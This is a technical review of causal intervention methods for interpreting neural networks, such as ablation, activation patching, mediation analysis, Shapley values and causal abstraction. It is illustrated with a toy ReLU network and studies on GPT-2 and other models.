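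Forcing a neuron's value can also show whether to label it a cause of a single decision. Debbi (2024), in *CausAdv*, removes each filter in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier and calls it causal if the probability of the predicted class falls. Debbi then looks for unusual patterns in these falls to detect images that an attacker has subtly altered. The rule is too narrow as a definition of a cause. On the input (1, 0), h1 and h2 can each stand in for the other, so neither would count as a cause. The rule also classes a filter as non-causal when removing it raises the probability, although such a filter clearly has an effect.

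### Combinations that never occur

Harradon and colleagues' worry about unnatural combinations of activations applies to these numbers. The small network never produces h1 = 0 with h2 = 1, the only on/off combination of the two neurons that no input produces.

This missing combination accounts for all of h2's apparent effect. Forcing h2 to 1 changes the output only for the two inputs where x1 is 0, and h1 is 0 for both. Forcing h1 to 1 never produces the missing combination, yet it raises the average output from 1/2 to 1. The evidence that h1 normally contributes to the output is therefore much stronger than the evidence that h2 does.

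Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that it is hard to patch neurons without creating states that never occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. If we take the first neuron's value from one natural state and the second's from another, the combined state can be r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. With enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In the small network, the natural states are three corners of a square, and patching can produce the fourth.

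They also found that three widely used interventions on language models pushed activations further from their natural values than chance variation would. Some published experiments multiply activations by up to 15.

An unnatural state can be harmless, for example if later layers ignore the difference. It can also produce the expected answer through a computation that the network never normally performs. Grant and colleagues construct a small ReLU network that sorts activations into classes A and B, then add the average difference between the classes to each B activation. The network then classifies both B activations as A, as intended, but for one of them this answer comes entirely from a neuron that is inactive on every natural example of either class.

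Grant and colleagues stress that whether this matters depends on the claim. Someone explaining how the small network handles its four inputs shouldn't credit h2 for outputs in a state that never occurs. But someone planning to cut h1 to make the network fairer needs to know what h2 does when h1 is 0, because the repaired network will be in that state.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether an analyst can detect the misleading cases. They added pathways to four language models, designed to stay inactive on every test prompt and switch on only when an intervention pushed the later layers out of their normal state. They then switched the pathways off to identify which successful interventions had depended on them.

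The distance between a patched state and the nearest natural states worked badly as a warning of a misleading success. Liu and Chen scored each detector by how often it ranked a misleading success above a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task about gendered pronouns, two such distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading states tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones were.

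Their own test instead restricts each neuron in later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The state h1 = 0, h2 = 1 is this harder case, because each value is normal by itself.

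In unmodified versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task for one method, an automated search that had to avoid the main directions in which the activations vary. The low figures are only partly reassuring, because the test often misses unnatural combinations of neuron values.

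### What patching one place at a time can establish

Patching can also fail because it tests too few of the network's states. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, November 2026) proves that some explanations of a network give the same results for every patch to a single component but different results when two components change together.

Take h1 and h3 on the input (0, 0). Here h2 is 0, so h3 = 1 − h1 as long as h1 is between 0 and 1. If we patch h1, the two neurons move along that line. If we patch h3, h1 stays at 0. No single patch leaves these two lines, so we can add to the true rule, y = 1 − h3, any term that is zero on both. One such rival is

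y = 1 − h3 + h1(h1 + h3 − 1)

| Intervention on the input (0, 0) | h1 | h3 | True output | Rival's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Force h1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Force h3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Force h1 to 1 and hold h3 at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We can tell the two rules apart only by the last row. In the small network we can check the equation for y, but in a large network many layers may lie between a component and the output.

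Kadu and colleagues calculate how much of a rule single patches leave undetermined when the rule is a polynomial of degree three or less. With two components, such a rule has 10 coefficients. Patching one component varies it along a line, where a cubic has 4 coefficients. The two lines share one point, so single patches determine 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 combinations of coefficients and leave 3, or 30.0%, undetermined. With five components, they determine 16 out of 56 and leave 71.4% undetermined.

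These figures assume that each component responds linearly to earlier ones. Polynomial terms are harder to hide for some nonlinear responses. If the connection is a normalisation (a step that rescales activations), the simplest hidden term has degree five. If it is a softmax (the step that turns scores into proportions), no polynomial term can be hidden. The theorems describe idealised pairs of components, and Kadu and colleagues don't claim that a whole transformer has exact blind spots.

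In 185 runs on three trained language models, every cubic rule had some effect on the results of single patches, because the recomputed values scatter around the line instead of staying on it. But single patches gave weak evidence, since in 171 of the runs the mean square of the hidden term predicted from the connection was more than ten times larger when both components changed at once than when only one did.

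The remedy is to run the missing combinations. For components A and B, Kadu and colleagues compute

T = Y(both changed) − Y(A changed, B held) − Y(B changed) + Y(neither changed)

where Y is the output and "held" means that B keeps its original value. If T is 0, B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. For h1 and h3 in the table, the true rule gives T = 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, and the rival gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

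They applied this to the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Some attention heads in this circuit copy the right name to the output, and earlier heads steer them away from the repeated name. Changing an earlier head altered a copying head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. On 24 new prompts, the changes again stayed below limits set in advance, but a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive.

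In this circuit, analysts can reuse a copying head's measured effect with little error. But the test fixes the copying head's output, so it doesn't measure how the earlier heads change what that head copies, which is their main role in the published account of the circuit.

### Cutting the paths out of a neuron

An analyst can also change a neuron's outgoing weights instead of forcing its activation. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024) set these weights to zero or multiply them by a number β below 1. Cutting all of a neuron's outgoing weights has the same effect as zero ablation, but cutting only some of them isolates particular paths. In the small network, cutting the path from x1 to h1 gives an average output of 1/4, cutting the path from x1 to h2 leaves it at 1/2, and cutting both gives 0.

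The method works backwards from one class, using images that belong to it:

1. Cut the path from each neuron in the last hidden layer to the output for that class, and record the change on every image.
2. Use a t-test at the 0.05 level to find the neurons whose average effect differs from zero. Call a neuron *critical* if cutting its path lowers the output, and *harmful* if cutting it raises the output.
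3. Move back one layer. For each neuron there, cut all its paths to the critical neurons at once, and test the effect on the output in the same way.
4. Repeat until the first layer.

Following only the paths to critical neurons saves a great deal of computation. The significance test is a weaker part of the design. With enough images, even a tiny average effect becomes significant, so passing the test doesn't show that a neuron matters much. The test can also produce false positives. If none of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer of LeNet, one of the networks in the study, had any average effect, about four would still pass.

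Ahmad and colleagues checked whether the results depend on β by running the method 1,000 times on four image classifiers, with values of β up to about 0.5. Between 98% and 100% of the neurons it ever selected appeared in every run, which is good evidence that the exact strength of the cut doesn't matter. In the small network, too, any β below 1 lowers the average output for h1 and leaves it unchanged for h2. But every value of β moves the activation towards zero, so such a test would not reveal the disagreements between zero, the mean and one.

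They also masked the critical neurons for a class, starting with those that had the largest effects. Accuracy on that class fell sharply before they had masked 20% of the critical neurons. Masking half of them removed at most 3.8% of the network's neurons on average. The main results don't include the same test with randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to say how much of the fall depended on which neurons were masked.

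Like zero ablation, cutting paths can't detect a neuron that matters because its output is 0. When x1 is 1, the small network outputs 1 because h3 is 0. Cutting the path from h3 to y then changes nothing, so the search would find no critical neuron in the last hidden layer and would never reach h1. Forcing h3 to 1 would reverse the decision on both inputs where x1 is 1.

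## Dividing an effect among neurons that act together

When the small network's input changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), its output rises from 0 to 1. Both h1 and h2 rise from 0 to 1 as well, and either one is enough to produce the new output. To see how much each contributes, we can give each neuron its value from one input or the other, then recompute h3 and y:

| Value from (1, 0) | Value from (0, 0) | Output |
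|---|---|---|
| Neither | h1 and h2 | 0 |
| h1 | h2 | 1 |
| h2 | h1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | Neither | 1 |

Patching h1 into the run on (0, 0) raises the output by 1, and so does patching h2. These effects sum to 2, although the output rose by only 1. If we instead start from the run on (1, 0) and replace either neuron's value with its value from (0, 0), the output stays at 1, so each neuron seems to contribute nothing. Replacing both lowers the output by 1.

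The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. It is 1 − 2 = −1 when we add the neurons' new values and 1 − 0 = 1 when we remove them. The sign depends on the starting point, but both interactions arise because h1 and h2 duplicate each other on this input.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause affects an outcome. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The aspirin is the mediator. In a neural network, the change of input is the cause and a hidden neuron is the mediator.

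Let x* be the reference input, x the new input and M the mediator. Y(x, M(x*)) stands for the output on x when M is forced to the value it takes on x*. The three effects are

- total effect = Y(x) − Y(x*)
- natural direct effect = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*)
- natural indirect effect = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*)

To measure the direct effect, the analyst changes the input and holds the mediator at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, the analyst uses an activation patch, which keeps the original input but gives the mediator the value it takes under the changed input.

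The total effect is 1. With h3 as the mediator, the indirect effect is 1 and the direct effect is 0, because the whole effect passes through h3. With h1 as the mediator, the indirect effect is 1, but the direct effect is also 1, because h2 carries the change when h1 doesn't. The direct and indirect effects then don't sum to the total effect because of an interaction, as with effects that pass from one input to another.

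### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to find which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes about occupations. They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it.

For example, after "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. The effects are proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

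To test neurons, the researchers used 2,873 sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions. They kept the profession in the sentence and patched in the values that neurons at that word would take for "man" or "woman". To test attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They patched in the attention pattern that the head would have if the last word were "he".

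The effects were concentrated in a small share of the heads and neurons. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5. About 4% of the neurons matched the effect of all the neurons. A randomly initialised network had almost no bias, with a total effect of 0.12 on the professions, compared with 112.28 for the trained network.

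A small set of neurons can match the full effect even when the other components also affect the output, because many of those others reduce the effect and partly cancel the rest. Of the selected neurons, 57% were in the first hidden layer or the word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word before any layer processes it. Patching a word's whole embedding is the same as replacing the word, so high scores in the embedding partly measure the effect of the input.

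Vig and colleagues also compared the sum of the separate effects with the effect of patching everything at once. For heads, the two differed by at most 11.3%. For neurons, the gap was enormous:

| Model | Sum of separate neuron effects | Effect of all neurons together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 |

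Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects. Some of this amplification may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4.8% (an effect of 0.048), their separate effects would sum to 4.8, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 109, an effect of 108. On a logarithmic scale, the same effects would add up, with no interaction. Vig and colleagues report that their results hold under other measures of bias, but the size of an interaction always depends on the scale of the outcome.

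### The interaction term in a patching result

Vig and colleagues patched new values into the reference run. It is now more common to go the other way and patch the reference value into the normal run, which measures what the output loses:

removal effect = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*))

Many researchers have treated this as another estimate of the indirect effect. In June 2026, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that it contains an extra term:

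removal effect = natural indirect effect + interaction

interaction = Y(x) − Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) + Y(x*)

For h1, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the removal effect is 1 − 1 = 0. (The names can cause confusion. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a convention from epidemiology in which the removal effect is the "natural indirect effect", and Vig's version is the "pure indirect effect".)

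The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on whether the rest of the network receives the new input or the reference. In the small network, the rest of the network is h2, which carries information around h1. In a transformer, information can similarly bypass any component through the running total.

The interaction disappears if the component, or everything that bypasses it, has the same output on both inputs. It also disappears if their effects on the final output add, as they do when the later layers are linear over the relevant range. For smooth networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

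interaction = δM · H · δB

where δM is the change in the component's output, δB is the change in the bypass, and H is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the final output between them.

The interaction in the small network disappears when the change to x1 is smaller. If x1 rises from 0 to 0.4, h1 and h2 both rise to 0.4 and y rises to 0.8. Patching either neuron alone raises y by 0.4, so the separate effects sum to exactly the total. They add up because the sum inside h3 stays positive, where a ReLU is linear. When x1 rises to 1, that sum falls from 1 to −1 and crosses zero, where the ReLU's slope changes.

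The choice of reference input therefore matters a great deal. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by indirect effect and by removal effect gave nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.996) on a grammar task whose two inputs differ by one word. For completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, the correlation was 0.919 when the reference swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names with no repetition. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

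Artificial test cases can hide the problem. Researchers compiled 129 small transformers from known programs to test interpretability methods, and in 99 of them the components practically didn't interact.

### Hidden and inflated heads

The circuit that completes the Mary and John sentences is a good place to look for misleading scores, because researchers had already removed groups of its heads together and worked out what they do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using the reference with unrelated names. The outcome is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names, where a logit is the raw score a word receives before the model turns scores into probabilities. Ranks are in brackets:

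| Head | Role | Indirect effect | Removal effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name | 2.58 (1st) | 0.29 (12th) | −2.28 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the right name | 1.09 (2nd) | −0.47 (142nd) | −1.56 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | Backup for the copying heads | 0.48 (4th) | 0.11 (20th) | −0.37 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Steers copying away from the repeated name | −0.02 (133rd) | 1.21 (1st) | 1.24 |
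| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.02 (19th) | 1.08 (2nd) | 1.06 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Works against the right name | −1.61 (144th) | −1.25 (144th) | 0.37 |

Removal does not show what the copying heads contribute. The second copying head even appears harmful, since the model does better without it. Patching into the reference run does not show what the heads that detect the repeated name contribute, because they have almost no effect unless other heads are also responding to the repetition.

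Both columns are correct. An analyst needs the removal effect when planning to cut one head, and the indirect effect when looking for heads that can produce the right name by themselves. But ranking heads by only one of these and keeping the top few will leave out part of the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a finding rather than trying to eliminate it.

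A head's interaction score doesn't identify which other heads it interacts with. Four backup heads behave like the copying heads and have negative scores. Three of them have about the same effect with or without the copying heads, though their behavior and scores might suggest a larger effect without them. Removing the copying heads raises the effect of a different backup head, with a score of only −0.07, from 0.05 to 0.31.

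Groups of heads interact too. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by about 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 once the circuit is removed. A common test of a circuit removes everything outside it, so it would measure only the increase.

The effect of removing a set of components together equals the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Two neurons have one interaction term, and the 26 heads of this circuit have 67,108,837.

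### Compensation by later layers

In the small network, h2 makes up for the loss of h1 without changing. In larger networks, removing one component can also change what later components do.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads, in a paper of the same name. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the chosen word's logit if all later layers keep their original outputs. The total effect also includes how later layers respond to the replacement.

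The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers (blocks of ordinary neurons), which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less. For the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model responded this way even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. Earlier work had suggested that networks learn to compensate from dropout.

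Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same self-repair after removing single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, on ordinary text and in several families of models. The repair was partial on average and very erratic. On some words it more than made up for the missing head, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, where no other head or neuron can respond. The cause is normalisation, which divides the running total by its size before the model computes its scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of repair. In such cases, no backup component has replaced the missing head's contribution.

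Compensation also varies with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed name-copying heads from models in the Pythia family and compared how much each model restored when the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the model with 12 billion restored about 0.12.

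Much of the difference comes from heads that suppress whichever name the copying heads have promoted. They subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so removing the copying heads can lift much more suppression in the smallest. The effect of removing heads can therefore be near zero in one model and large in another, even when those heads contribute equally in both.

The release of suppression suggests that some apparent backups are not responding to damage. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's output during ordinary runs in five of seven model families. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, although it does show compensation.

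Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this explanation directly in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They found one or two neurons that carry about half of a model's verdict on whether a statement is true, then weakened and reversed that signal in steps. A backup component should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while a component that always opposes the signal should change in proportion to it.

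Across four models, 68 of 81 later components fitted the proportional pattern, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. In the median case, a line fitted at three signal strengths predicted a component's response at two intermediate strengths to within 9% of its range. In the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also fitted the pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

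This is good evidence that emergency backups aren't the usual explanation, at least on these two tasks, but it doesn't rule them out. Most smooth responses look linear over a short range, and three of the ten heads didn't fit. Estimates of how much normalisation contributes also disagree. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu put it at 4.5% or less, but they reversed a signal instead of deleting a head, which doesn't necessarily make the running total smaller.

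*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports compensation outside language models, in networks that make predictions from tables of data. However, one of these networks, TabPFN(2.5), typically didn't recover from the loss of an early layer.

### Actual causes among hidden neurons

McGrath and colleagues ask which of two layers was responsible for the original output if the later one makes up for the loss of the earlier one. They suggest that the theory of actual causes may help. We can try the Halpern-Pearl definition on the small network first.

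Take the output of 1 on the input (1, 0), with only hidden neurons as candidates and only non-negative values, since a ReLU never produces any others. Forcing h3 to 1 changes the output to 0, so {h3} is an actual cause. Forcing h1 to 0 changes nothing. Holding h2 at its actual value of 1 doesn't help. Forcing both h1 and h2 to 0 does change the output. The minimal causes are therefore {h3} and {h1, h2}. (If we allowed negative values, forcing h1 to −1 would change the output too, and h1 would be a cause by itself.)

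Compensation gives a different result. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy model in which the output is x + f. Normally x equals the input u and the backup f is 0, but if someone changes x, f becomes u. Suppose u is 1, x and f can each be 0 or 1, and we ask what caused the output to be at least 1.

Forcing x to 0 makes its backup, f, equal 1, so the output stays at 1. But if we also hold f at its actual value of 0, the output falls to 0. Under this definition, x is therefore an actual cause, with f as the contingency. The unused backup f isn't a cause, because forcing it to 1 only raises the output.

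Removing one component at a time gives an effect of 0 for h1, h2 and x, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Under the definition, h1 and h2 are jointly a cause, while x is a cause by itself. An analyst can test for the second case by removing a component while holding later components at their original values, which is how McGrath and colleagues define a direct effect.

The degree of responsibility assigns each variable a number. The contingency for x contains one variable, so x gets 1/2. If we count the other member of a joint cause in the same way, h1 and h2 get 1/2 each, and h3 gets 1.

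### Shapley values for neurons

Shapley values must sum to the total effect, but removal effects and responsibilities need not. With h1 and h2 as the players, the first neuron in an ordering raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing. Each neuron comes first in half of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) apply this rule to whole networks in *Neuron Shapley*. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the neurons in S work normally and the rest are fixed at their mean activations. In a network of n neurons, the score of neuron i is

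φi = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. A neuron that never changes the performance scores 0, two interchangeable neurons score the same, and the scores for two performance measures can be added together. No other way of dividing up the full performance has all of these properties.

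The scores depend on which neurons we include in the analysis. Suppose we include h3 and fix absent neurons at their values from (0, 0). The output is then 1 only if h3 is present along with at least one of h1 and h2. The neuron h3 completes this combination in four of the six possible orders, and h1 and h2 complete it in one each, so the scores for h3, h1 and h2 are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Including h3 cuts the score for h1 from 1/2 to 1/6, although the network is the same and h3 only passes on what it receives.

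In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, Ghorbani and Zou found that a few filters had high scores and most had scores close to 0. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The test shows that high-scoring filters matter, but not that the scores had to account for interactions, since removing filters one at a time might have identified many of the same ones.

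### What each rule measures and costs

The rules give different answers for the small network because they answer different questions. The table compares the input (1, 0) with the reference (0, 0), and the last column gives the approximate number of runs that n neurons need for one pair of inputs:

| Rule | h1 | h2 | h3 | Question | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0 | 0 | 1 | What is lost without this neuron alone? | n |
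| Single patch into the reference run | 1 | 1 | 1 | What can this neuron produce alone? | n |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | What does it add on average, over all orders? | Up to 2ⁿ |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | How many others must we change or hold fixed before this neuron decides the outcome? | Up to 3ⁿ |

The count used for responsibility is based on the same three roles as the search for input causes, and it assumes that each neuron has one replacement value.

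Neurons can have the same Shapley values whether an output requires all of them or only one. Suppose that ten neurons are active and that an unwanted output appears if any one of them is active. Each has a Shapley value of 1/10, as it would if the output appeared only when all ten were active. Preventing the output requires switching off all ten neurons in the first case, but only one in the second. Responsibility distinguishes the cases, since it is 1/10 for each neuron in the first and 1 in the second. Removing a single neuron also has different effects, 0 and 1, but the zeros would lead an analyst to overlook all ten neurons in the first case.

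Shapley values are suited to dividing a total effect fairly among neurons, and responsibility to finding how many neurons to change. Removing one neuron at a time is enough when the plan is to change only one. When redundant neurons split credit, each can rank below a less important neuron that has no duplicate, which is one reason to score redundant neurons as a group.

The number of runs required often limits which sets of neurons can be tested. In the 139-neuron network that Sun and colleagues examined for gender bias, testing every neuron takes 139 runs per input, and testing every pair takes another 9,591. Testing every set is infeasible. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about language models in *Matryoshka Attribution*. A complete causal account of n components takes 2ⁿ runs, because the effect of a set may differ from the sum of its components' effects.

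Ghorbani and Zou avoid most of this computation by estimating the scores from a random sample of orders. They skip the early part of each order, where so few filters are present that the network doesn't work. They also stop sampling a filter once it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a face classifier with 2,976 filters, this last step reduced the samples needed from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters, and the scores hardly changed.

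Arora and colleagues rank components instead of dividing the effect among them. Their method learns a single ranking such that, for any k, keeping the top k components and patching the rest preserves as much of the original behaviour as possible. It tests components together throughout, so it can account for interactions without listing them. It leads a public benchmark for finding circuits, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. However, a single ranking forces each top-k set to contain all the smaller ones, and the best pair of neurons may not include the best single neuron. In the small network, keeping h1 is enough to preserve the output on the input (1, 0), so once h1 is ranked first, keeping h2 as well adds nothing. Yet changing that output by cutting first-layer neurons requires cutting both.

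## Choosing the unit: a neuron, a direction or a group

On the input (1, 0), h1 and h2 can each replace the other, so neither seems necessary. But h3 depends on the first hidden layer only through the sum h1 + h2. If we set this sum to 0, h3 is 1 and y is 0 on all four inputs, so the whole effect of x1 passes through the sum.

Rules for dividing credit take the list of units as given, and here a better list would have included h1 + h2. (One layer later, h3 carries the whole effect by itself, but a large network may have no such neuron.)

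### One neuron with two jobs

Suppose the network had a second output, z = h1 − h2. On binary inputs, z is 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The neuron h1 now has two jobs, and each job depends on both neurons. When x1 is 0, both outputs are 0 whatever we remove, so the table covers only the other two inputs:

| Intervention | y on (1, 0) | z on (1, 0) | y on (1, 1) | z on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
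| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Force h1 to 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Force h2 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Force both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Force h1 + h2 to 0, keep h1 − h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing either neuron alone damages z and still lets x1 affect y. Removing both stops x1 from affecting y but also destroys z. Only the last intervention stops x1 from affecting y and leaves z intact. On (1, 1) it requires h1 = 1/2 and h2 = −1/2, although a ReLU cannot output a negative number. This is harmless here because the rest of the network depends only on the sum and difference of h1 and h2.

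We can treat a layer's activations as the coordinates of a point, with one axis per neuron. A *direction* is then a weighted combination of neurons, such as h1 + h2. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it helps to represent several concepts. Geiger and colleagues trace the observation that such neurons exist to work from the 1980s. One explanation is *superposition*, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions are nearly at right angles to one another.

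Two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120° apart. A feature with strength 1 then reads as 1 along its own direction and as −1/2 along the other two, and a ReLU turns the −1/2 into 0. The readings are therefore exact when only one feature is active. If two features with strength 1 are active at once, each reads as 1/2. Networks can tolerate this interference when most features are absent from most inputs. But with three features and only two neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron.

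### Groups, directions and learned features

The simplest alternative to a single neuron is a group of neurons or filters whose values the analyst forces at the same time. This requires no new method except a way to choose the group. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) builds groups greedily, adding the neuron that most improves the result at each step. Groups of whole neurons generally did worst of the three kinds of unit it tested. A greedy search can also stall on redundant neurons such as h1 and h2, because removing only one of them may change nothing. Groups also can't separate two functions that the same neurons perform.

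A direction can separate features that share a neuron, but there are infinitely many directions. Alignment search finds one that plays a specified role in a computation, so it needs a hypothesis about what the network computes.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no such hypothesis. It is a second network, trained on a large collection of activations from one place in the first. It approximates each activation vector as a sum

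h ≈ a1f1 + a2f2 + … + amfm

where the f's are fixed directions, the a's are their strengths on the current input, and m is often many times the number of neurons. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so most of the a's are 0 on any given input. Harradon and colleagues' autoencoders compressed the activations, whereas these spread them out. To ablate feature j, the analyst subtracts ajfj from the activations and leaves everything else alone, including the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. To *steer* with it, the analyst adds a multiple of fj.

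In the first hidden layer of the small network, (h1, h2) takes only the values (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The sparsest exact description with two features uses the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0), because no input then needs more than one of them. The feature with direction (1, 1) is active only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the feature with direction (1, 0) only when both inputs are 1. Ablating whichever feature is active changes y from 1 to 0, so this avoids the false zeros that came from ablating single neurons. But the sparse description splits x1 into two features, "x1 without x2" and "x1 with x2", and an analyst who wants to remove the influence of x1 has to find both.

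The standard training objective also does not include the network's output. A feature may describe the activations well but have no effect on the prediction, so its effect still has to be measured.

### Causal abstraction

Choosing a unit usually involves a claim about what it does, for example that h1 + h2 carries information about whether x1 is 1 to the rest of the network. Causal abstraction is a way to test such a claim. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two and then adds the third. If so, some group of neurons stores the first sum. To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but give those neurons the values they have when the input is (4, 5, 6). If they store the first sum, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

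For the small network, the steps are:

1. Write the hypothesis as a simpler causal model. Here a single variable P copies x1, and the output copies P.
2. Map P to a place in the network and state which activations correspond to which value. For example, map P to h1 + h2, with 0 meaning P = 0, and 1 or 2 meaning P = 1.
3. Choose a *base* input and a *source* input. Run the simple model on the base input with P set to its value on the source input.
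4. Do the same in the network, using the mapped activations. This is an *interchange intervention*, another name for an activation patch.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for other pairs of inputs. The share of matches is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs. In eight of them, the base and source have different values of x1, so the simple model predicts that the swap changes the output:

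| Activations swapped | Matches in all 16 pairs | Matches in the 8 pairs with a predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 14 | 6 |
| h2 | 10 | 2 |
| h1 − h2, keeping the sum | 8 | 0 |
| h1 + h2, keeping the difference | 16 | 8 |

Only the sum passes every test. The score can be misleading, because swapping something with no effect on y still gives an accuracy of 50%, as the third row shows. The second column of results avoids this problem.

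A perfect score also gives a way to simplify the network. Geiger and colleagues prove that any mapping of this kind breaks down into three operations: dropping some variables, merging groups of variables, and merging values. In the small network, we get the simple model by dropping h3, merging h1 and h2 into one variable, and merging that variable's values (1, 1) and (1, 0).

### A test on a language model

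Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences combine words like "every", "some" and "not" with adjectives and adverbs. The program that labels the examples works up a tree, comparing matching words, then matching phrases, then whole sentences. The researchers wanted to know whether a trained network does something similar.

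They tested BERT, a pretrained language model they had fine-tuned for the task, and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions. BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right and the BiLSTM got 46.3%.

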